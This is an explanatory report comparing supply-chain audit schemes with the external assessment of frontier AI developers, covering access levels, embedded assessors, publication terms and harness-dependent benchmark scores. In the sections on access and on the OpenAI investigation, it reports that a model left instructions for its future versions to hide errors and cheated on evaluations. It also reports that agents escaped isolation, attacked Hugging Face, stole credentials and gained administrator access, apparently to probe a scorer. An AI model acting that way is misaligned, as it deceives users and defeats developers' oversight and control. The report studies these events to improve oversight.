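Some schemes failed because their rules did not cover the most important danger. Governments launched the Kimberley Process in 2003 to keep "conflict diamonds" out of trade, and it requires an official certificate for each international shipment of rough diamonds. But it defines conflict diamonds as only those that finance rebels against legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army killed miners while taking over the Marange diamond fields. The diamonds did not meet the definition because the abuser was the government.

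The member governments restricted exports from Marange for a time, then let them resume in 2011. They decide by consensus, which makes it hard to punish a member or widen the definition. Global Witness, which had campaigned for the scheme's creation, left in protest in 2011. A jeweller could show a customer a valid certificate for a diamond from Marange, and the customer would probably take it to mean much more than it did.

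Factory audits had the same problem, with more immediate consequences. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a respected international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but many of the victims died behind barred windows and locked exits, which an inspector should have noticed.

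In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working under a European retailers' scheme had visited at least two of the clothing factories inside to check working conditions, but the scheme did not require them to assess whether the building was structurally sound. The owner had added floors without proper permission. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, but managers ordered people back to work.

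The two disasters call for different remedies. The audit at Ali Enterprises missed the danger even though the standard covered fire safety, so better checks on auditors might have helped. At Rana Plaza, even a flawless audit under the same rules could have missed the danger, and only an audit with a different scope, done by engineers, was likely to find it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the programme covered about 1,600 factories. It differed from earlier audit schemes in several ways:

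- Engineers inspected the buildings' structure, wiring and fire exits.
- The Accord employed or hired the inspectors itself and published their reports.
- Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs.
- If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
- Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises.

When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had completed roughly 85% of the repairs required by the original inspections. The Accord had also cut off scores of factories that would not cooperate. Unions used the arbitration clause twice, and both cases ended in settlements. In one, a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

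These results were much better than those of ordinary factory audits, but the binding contract may not fully explain them. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies set up a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members accepted weaker legal obligations and did not share control with unions. The Alliance also reported that its factories had finished most of their repairs by 2018. Both programmes used engineers, published results, cut off factories that refused to act, and worked under intense public attention after the disaster. The contract probably mattered most for keeping brands committed once that attention faded.

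Even the Accord had gaps. Its inspections did not cover boilers, and in 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory in the programme. The Accord later added boilers to its inspections, and could do so fairly quickly because it had its own engineers and a continuing relationship with the factories. At the Kimberley Process, dozens of governments would have to agree to a new definition.

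### What makes auditors accurate

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay an outside firm to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator that tested an alternative.

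The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. The new arrangement changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, about one in five.
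4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Independent engineers also took their own measurements at plants that had kept the old system, to check its accuracy. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors picked a number that would pass.

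Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another). The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

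The random assignment makes it very likely that the new arrangement caused these improvements. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment exactly how much each one contributed. Repeat measurements alone would give a dishonest auditor good reason to fear being caught. If engineers re-check one reading in five at random, there is an 89% chance that they will re-check at least one of ten falsified readings (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

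Evidence from factories points the same way, though it is weaker. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied the records of a large auditing firm. The sample consisted of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006, according to Human Rights Watch. In a later summary, the same researchers list four circumstances in which auditors recorded fewer violations:

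- members of the team had audited that supplier before
- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was a man
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

These auditors were not assigned at random, so other explanations are possible. A factory on its second visit from the same team may have fixed its problems, and a supplier that offers to pay may have fewer violations. The data also include only the violations that auditors recorded, not all those that existed. But it is hard to see why factories would be safer when the visiting team is inexperienced or all male, so at least part of the pattern probably comes from the auditors. The finding on payment also agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which used random assignment. The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers pay their assessors.

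Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones by word of mouth or in a separate email. The customer who ordered the audit might still learn about those violations, but other companies relying on the shared report would not. A complete written report is therefore more important when an audit is shared.

### When shared audits worked

The schemes that worked best had three or four things in common, though none of the schemes had everything.

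| Arrangement | Who had leverage | Did a few firms control the chain? | Checks on auditors | What followed from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMI smelter audits | Manufacturers, together | Yes, the smelters | Extensive, but no comparison of purchases between smelters | Repairs, then loss of the listing |
| ITSCI tags | Smelters and exporters | No | Incident reports and checks of mine output | Suspension, though a rival scheme might accept the exporter |
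| Kimberley Process | Governments that barred uncertified diamonds | Partly, through official export offices | Visits by other members | Suspension, if members agreed |
| Factory audits before 2013 | Usually each brand alone | No | Few | Often a private request to improve |
| Bangladesh Accord | More than 200 brands, together | No | Public reports and union oversight | Repairs, then loss of every signatory's business |
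| Gujarat experiment | The state regulator | No | Random repeat measurements | Government penalties |

Buyers' leverage over a supplier depends on how many of them insist. Suppose a smelter makes $10 million a year in profit and would have to spend $4 million more to buy only clean ore. If customers who provide 60% of its profit demand a listing, refusing would cost it $6 million, so it complies. If customers who provide half of that $6 million stop insisting, refusing costs only $3 million and the smelter leaves the scheme. The customers who still insist then get nothing. A partial loss of pressure from manufacturers could therefore matter a great deal, and a legal duty on every buyer can help even if it is fairly modest.

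Auditing is more affordable when a supply chain passes through only a few firms, but that doesn't make auditors honest or well informed. The two clearest successes, the Accord and the Gujarat experiment, covered hundreds of separate factories or plants. RMI audits at the smelters, which are few, and still seems to have missed smuggled coltan. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to audit, which will save a great deal of money, but RMI's experience suggests that having so few may do little beyond lowering costs.

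The kind of check auditors face also matters. RMI approves audit firms, sends observers to watch auditors at work and puts each report through three rounds of quality review. These measures can catch careless auditing, but they are less likely to reveal that a careful auditor was shown false papers, because the observer and the reviewer look at the same papers. In Gujarat, the engineers went back to the chimney and measured again. A similar check is possible for an AI evaluation if a second team can run the same test on the same model, but not if the judgement exists only as a signed opinion.

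Finally, consequences worked best when they gave the audited company a reason to fix a fault instead of hiding it. A factory that expects to lose its customers as soon as an auditor finds a cracked column has a strong reason to hide it from the auditor. Under the Accord, brands had to help make repairs affordable and, for the first two years, keep ordering from Bangladesh. They stopped buying from a factory only if it refused to make the repairs.

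## What outside assessors may see, and who pays them

The engineers in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement because they had access to the chimney. An AI developer usually decides how much access outside assessors get to its models, records and staff, and that access largely determines what they can find out.

### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose Ames returns to assess Larch's next model through the public interface, the website or programming connection that customers use. Ames needs only one clear example to prove that the product does something dangerous. It doesn't need a contract for this, so Larch can't choose the tester or edit the report, although it could close Ames's account. But Ames often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, so it can't say what the model would do without the filter.

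Assessors with early access may have trouble keeping up with changes to the product. After the UK AI Security Institute broke through GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim alone.

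Ames can use a version without safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. METR had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the finished model and its raw written reasoning. But this kind of test covers only the model that the developer hands over, so Ames would not know if Larch's engineers were using a stronger one internally.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and records of the model's reasoning help an assessor work out when a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might never have learned of this. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo's own tests found no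 evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly working against its developers) than recent OpenAI models and earlier checkpoints did. Such a comparison is useful, but it would not reveal a fault that all of those models shared.

Company documents and interviews show what people did with the results. They can't show that Larch handed over every document.

| Access | A claim it can verify | A claim it cannot verify |
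|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Larch's product wrote working attack code on a given day | The model could not do so without its filters, or could |
| Model without safeguards | With these tools, the model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks | Larch has no stronger model in internal use |
| Checkpoints and reasoning records | The model began hiding errors midway through this training run | Larch's managers acted on the warning |
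| Documents and staff | The manager who approved the release had seen the failed tests | Larch has no undisclosed training run |

Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Only the access described in the last row of the table gives an assessor much information about those procedures.

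Time also limits what outside assessors can find. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long they had before several releases. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and the UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. An assessor on that schedule can run tests it has already built, but it has little time to follow up a strange result, even with deep access.

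### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader who sees "independently audited" can't tell whether the auditor spent a week with the public product or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear, with the auditor having to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Scope and access | Duration | Confidence claimed | Recommended for |
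|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system: several versions, reasoning records, filters on and off, a few internal documents | Usually a few weeks | No glaring faults, if the company's statements are true | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice: safety cases, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Months at least | Direct evidence supports the conclusion, though a careful fraud could escape notice | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
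| AAL-3, high | The whole company: full access to models and authority to examine anything | Several years | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | No one yet, because it is at least very difficult today |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware, with inspections at short notice | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | No one yet, though it might one day support an agreement between the US and China |

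At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat the company's own capability tests and confirm that the company followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They define "the most advanced developers" roughly as companies that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

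They also estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a developer with billions in revenue. The staff time required and the risk that secrets leak are probably harder for developers to accept.

An assurance level describes how confident an auditor can be in its findings, not how safe the company is. An auditor with years of full access could conclude, with high assurance, that the safeguards are terrible. Companies will be tempted to advertise a high level anyway, so a report should put the level and the finding in the same sentence.

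Two rules in the proposal would make the levels harder to abuse. An audit's conclusion would lapse when something important changed, such as the model or its filters. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. Without the second rule, a company could learn which requests lead to unfavorable findings and refuse them.

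Scope, access and duration don't always increase together, so a single scale doesn't always fit. An assessor might spend months with unreleased models and never see a record of who approved their use. In late 2026 OpenAI agreed to several such mixed arrangements, after an investigation showed that inside access was valuable but that a short visit limited what assessors could learn.

### Six days inside OpenAI

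After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

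According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. In a report that August, METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

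Testing a public product could not have established any of this. But the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have 180 hours, enough to read less than a third of the messages. The investigators acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

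These problems affect some findings more than others. Software can count messages and trace stolen credentials fairly reliably, but judging why hundreds of agents joined an attack depends on reading their messages in context, which is the task the investigators trusted their tools with least.

They also examined only one incident. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, and six days of work on one breach isn't enough to determine whether it is true.

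### From a promise to a contract

An embedded assessor works inside the company for an extended period, often on its premises and devices. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to have permanent assessors with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards.

Anthropic had already tried narrower versions. It had given Greenblatt employee-level access by July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). That autumn METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied full and redacted drafts and answered follow-up questions with more unpublished evidence. METR also looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, in an exercise it described in March (METR,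 2026). It regards such work as practice for embedding assessors. Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report, while some of METR's own staff received only a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
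| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings to appear as the work progresses |

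Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that assessors try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. The pilot covers four such claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. To check these claims, Apollo will receive relevant code, training data and reasoning records, and can query model checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but UA.News reports that the company agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

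METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as many transcripts and some safety-case documents. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, and Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's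 executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations also intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

None of these programmes fits neatly into one assurance level. Apollo's four months and its access to checkpoints are typical of AAL-2 or higher, but AAL-2 also requires decision records and interviews across departments. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as a compliance audit would.

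### Approved colleagues and no Slack

Critics mainly object that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its own pilot falls short, writing that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries the NPR story, reports that Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

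Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved co-workers.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

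OpenAI has good reasons to keep assessors out of some of its messages, which presumably contain trade secrets, personal matters and legal advice. It could partly address the objection by opening only the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents. The rule about conversations is harder to defend. An employee who knows of a serious problem is most useful to an assessor if the company doesn't know they are talking, and under these terms OpenAI would find out before the conversation got very far. Brundage and colleagues include whistleblowing channels in AAL-2 partly for this reason.

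Recent dismissals make it less likely that employees will come forward. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral witnesses, and OpenAI may have had proper grounds for dismissing them. Either way, a current employee deciding whether to speak to Apollo would have reason to be nervous.

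The most favourable reading is that the four projects are pilots. Nathan Calvin, who criticised METR's "extremely narrow" scope, still considers them a reasonable first step. The assessment planned for 2027 will be a good test of whether they are pilots, because Transluce has promised to report what OpenAI declines to show it.

### Who decides what the public reads

An assessor's findings are of limited use to others if the developer can block their publication. Developers have agreed to different publication terms, even with the same assessor.

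METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. METR still reported Sol's unusually high rate of cheating, which suggests that OpenAI used its right of approval with some restraint, but readers can't know whether METR left anything out.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted better terms for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside those companies. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

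Anthropic has also let METR judge its redactions. METR (2026) read the complete version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, assessed the redactions against four criteria, and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on unpublished evidence. In its 2025 review, METR had found the redactions justified on balance. This safeguard takes little extra work and is useful because, although the public still can't read the missing passages, somebody outside the company has checked whether they change the argument.

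Under the terms of OpenAI's pilots, OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from what they publish, including evidence for their conclusions, but both can say publicly how this affected their work. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also covers what may be the most valuable testimony, such as an engineer's account of a manager who dismissed a warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm such an account, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

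The remaining restriction, which could have the most serious effect, bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model was prone to the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face breach, it could not say so in its public report. The unredacted version would go to the Safety and Security Committee, and the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

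### Who chooses, pays and hires the assessor

OpenAI chose all four organisations. It isn't paying Transluce or its staff for the pilot, but it covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR has relied on developers in a similar way. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that companies had given METR non-public access and computing credits, but that METR had no formal arrangement to oversee them.

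An assessor that refuses payment avoids one conflict of interest, but it still needs the developer to grant it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor may suspect its future access depends on favourable findings, even if its fee does not. A developer can exploit this without dismissing anyone, because it can let a six-week pilot end and choose another assessor next time.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, which makes the work look more like consulting than auditing. Brundage and colleagues want the two kept strictly separate. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information relayed by thezvi. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it probably shouldn't count as independent assurance.

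Staff also move between developers and assessors. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he launched AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI auditing, in January 2026, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Balesni moved the other way, from Apollo to OpenAI. Former insiders know where to look, so a rule that kept them out would make audits worse. The greater risk may be assessors who hope for a job at the company they are examining, since developers pay far more than non-profits. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, and OpenAI includes such periods in its protocols.

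The assessors also belong to the same professional circle as the safety teams they examine. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and will now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and would benefit if companies adopted its recommendations. People who think the danger of rogue AI is exaggerated can object that such assessors will look for it everywhere, while those who distrust the companies can object that the assessors are too friendly to be blunt. Mother Jones leans towards the second complaint, and notes that OpenAI and the assessors describe their work as "collaborations".

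Neither charge shows that any particular finding is wrong. METR's report on Sol embarrassed OpenAI, and Apollo's found no substantial increase in the risk that Apollo exists to study. A shared outlook is more likely to affect which questions assessors ask. Three of OpenAI's four assessors concentrate on how models behave or how well OpenAI can detect that behavior, and the fourth studies models' inner workings. All four could do excellent work without checking, for example, whether a thief could copy the models. A broader mix of assessors, including security firms and accountants, would do more to fill such gaps than replacing one alignment laboratory with another.

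### Too few people to go round

The overlap exists partly because few people can do this work. METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the UK institute appear repeatedly in published accounts of pre-release tests. Greenblatt had employee-level access at Anthropic and then helped investigate OpenAI.

Demand for assessors could grow quickly. Apollo needs six people for one subject at one company. If each of the six developers that signed the White House Accord hosted four teams of that size all year, they would need 144 assessors. Those posts would be harder to fill than the same number at an accounting firm, because the assessors have to understand how to train and test frontier models, and the developers want to hire the same people.

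Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many of the experts own shares in frontier AI companies. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor should hold no shares in the company under audit, while other team members should disclose theirs. They also suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, so that no single organisation needs expertise in all of biology, security and corporate governance.

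A shortage of assessors in principle gives each one more bargaining power. If OpenAI needs a credible assessor and there are only four, those four could insist on the same minimum terms, but in November they accepted quite different ones. Transluce plans to document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard, which will make the differences easier to see.

### Random assignment, pooled fees and second looks

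The Gujarat experiment combined randomly assigned auditors, fees from a central fund and repeat measurements by engineers. OpenAI's pilots have none of these features. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay licensed IVOs, although the government could order a repeat assessment.

Assigning assessors at random removes the reward for leniency. Suppose the developer Larch pays an assessor $1 million a year, and has a 90% chance of rehiring a lenient one but only a 40% chance of rehiring a strict one. Being strict then costs the assessor an expected $500,000 in next year's fees. If an independent body instead chose the assessor at random from a list of eight, each would have a one-in-eight chance of getting the work however strict it had been, so being strict would not reduce its expected fees.

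A random draw may not offer much choice if the pool is small. Perhaps only three of the eight assessors can test a model's hacking skills, and one of those three has just hired somebody from Larch. A random draw also can't stop an assessor's staff from hoping for jobs at Larch, and it would disrupt long engagements, in which assessors gradually learn how a company works. A sensible compromise would be to assign a lead assessor at random for, say, three years, and let the developer object only on specific grounds such as security or a conflict of interest.

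Pooled payment would be simpler to introduce. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund, the $30 million would buy about thirty AAL-2 engagements at the lower end of the estimated cost. A fund would also let organisations such as Transluce expand without choosing between donations and fees from the companies they examine. But whoever controlled the fund would gain much of the influence that developers have now. If SAFA both managed the fund and set auditors' qualifications, as it plans to do, its founders could still favour assessors they were comfortable with. An independent board or a government agency would be a better choice to manage the fund.

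Repeat checks are the hardest of the three to copy. Another team could rerun a sample of an assessor's tests, but only if the developer had kept the checkpoints and the assessor had kept its settings. Embedded work is harder still to repeat because many of the records can't leave the company. The second team would need the same clearance, the same kind of workspace and probably much of the same access. That could be slow to arrange, since the developer took two months to get from a promise to four limited pilots.

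The teams might also disagree in good faith. Two teams asked whether a training run rewarded deception could sample different transcripts and interpret them differently, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. A second review would still show whether the conclusion depended on which team did the work, and it need not cover every finding. If a fund paid a second team to re-examine one in five of Apollo's findings, chosen after Apollo had submitted its report, Apollo would have to document all of them well enough for a stranger to check.

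## Why verifying a model differs from tracing goods

Suppose Ames gets all the access it wants, tests Larch's model thoroughly and signs a favourable report. Six weeks later, a bank starts using a Larch model and wants to know whether the report applies to that model. Companies that sell metal or timber answer this kind of question by recording the chain of custody. This method works much less well for AI models, mostly because it assumes that a product stays the same after it is checked.

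### Five ways to trace a material

*Chain of custody* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, describes five types of chain of custody, which differ in how closely the paperwork follows the material. For tin, the paperwork might be a certificate that no armed group profited from it.

| Type | What sellers do with the certified tin | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
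| Identity preserved | Keep it apart from all other tin | Certified tin from one known source |
| Segregated | Mix it only with other certified tin | Certified tin, perhaps from several sources |
| Controlled blending | Mix it with uncertified tin in a known proportion | Tin with, say, 25% certified material in every batch |
| Mass balance | Mix it in varying proportions and keep accounts of the totals | Possibly no certified tin, though the totals match over a set period |
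| Book and claim | Trade the certificate separately from the tin | Any tin, plus a certificate for tin that someone else may have received |

Book and claim suits electricity, because nobody can keep a wind farm's current apart from a coal plant's on the same grid. Companies can generally move down this table but not up it. For example, once a smelter has mixed certified tin with other tin, no later owner can sell the mixture as segregated.

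ISO also distinguishes buyers with an item-based expectation, who want the particular tonne they buy to be clean, from buyers with a market-based expectation, who are content if their money supports the production of a clean tonne somewhere. Mass balance and book and claim satisfy only the second group.

Anyone who relies on a safety test of an AI model expects the result to hold for the particular model they use. If 30% of the models on the market are safe, a hospital using an unsafe one is still at risk. The public also has an interest in every copy being safe, because one dangerous copy can do great harm however many safe copies are in use.

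### A refinery's accounts

Suppose a refinery takes in 30 tonnes of certified metal and 70 tonnes of uncertified metal in a month, melts them together and sells all 100 tonnes. Under mass balance, it may sell up to 30 tonnes as certified. If its invoices show 45 tonnes of certified sales, at least 15 tonnes carried a false label. An auditor can find this from the purchase and sales records without testing any metal.

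A refinery loses some metal in processing. The mass balance part of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) allows for this with a conversion factor. If the refinery loses 10%, its 30 certified tonnes let it sell only 27 tonnes as certified. The refinery must also balance its account within a fixed period and can't count the same tonne twice.

The method works because nobody can turn 30 tonnes of metal into 45, and because a refinery no longer has the metal it has sold. But each company balances only its own books, so smelters whose records appear sound could together buy more ore than a mine produced.

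### Where the comparison breaks down

Larch's model is a file of numbers. A trillion numbers, at one byte each, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Larch can make 50,000 copies of the version that Ames tested, so quantities don't need to balance as they do with goods. If someone stole one copy and altered it, Larch would still have the original, and nobody's accounts would show a surplus.

Origin also matters less for a model than for goods. Tin whose sale paid no militia stays conflict-free however often someone melts it, because that depends on a past event, but whether a model can break into a computer network depends on the model as it is now. Two versions that Larch trained in the same building in the same month could behave very differently, so a perfect record of where a model came from wouldn't show whether it was safe. Most of the work of verifying a model is checking the model itself.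 Even for goods, ISO warns that a chain of custody can't support claims about a product by itself, because someone also has to check that the product had the claimed characteristic to begin with.

A model's abilities can change after the check. An operator can write a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message), connect tools or raise the computing budget, all without changing the file. Fine-tuning changes the file. If the bank connects Larch's model to its email system, it may be running something that Ames never tested, even though the weights are the same.

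The harm may also happen before any sale, as it did when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. A chain of custody follows goods from supplier to customer, so it doesn't cover a product that stays with its maker. European law does cover some internal use. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company counts as placing a model on the market if it uses the model internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Larch could still argue that a model it used only for research falls outside this definition.

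Finally, ISO excludes services from the standard's scope, and most customers use frontier models as a service. The bank sends its questions to Larch's servers and never holds the model. Larch could replace the model overnight without changing the bank's contract or paperwork. If Larch tested one version and advertised the result for every related product, that would be close to book and claim, but its customers would probably assume it had preserved the identity of the tested model.

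### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on its harness, the software around the model. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two headline scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

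The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface. Between steps, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long sessions.

The two headline runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the scores for all six levels:

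| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two set-ups is 35.9 points when both use maximum reasoning effort and 80.5 points when both use low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run on the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, so a spending limit would not have kept Astra at the lower score.

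If a regulator had set a danger threshold at 80%, Astra would have scored below it at every effort level on the Standard harness and above it at every level on the stronger harness. Both sets of results are valid, since the Standard harness suits comparisons between companies and the stronger one suits judgements about danger.

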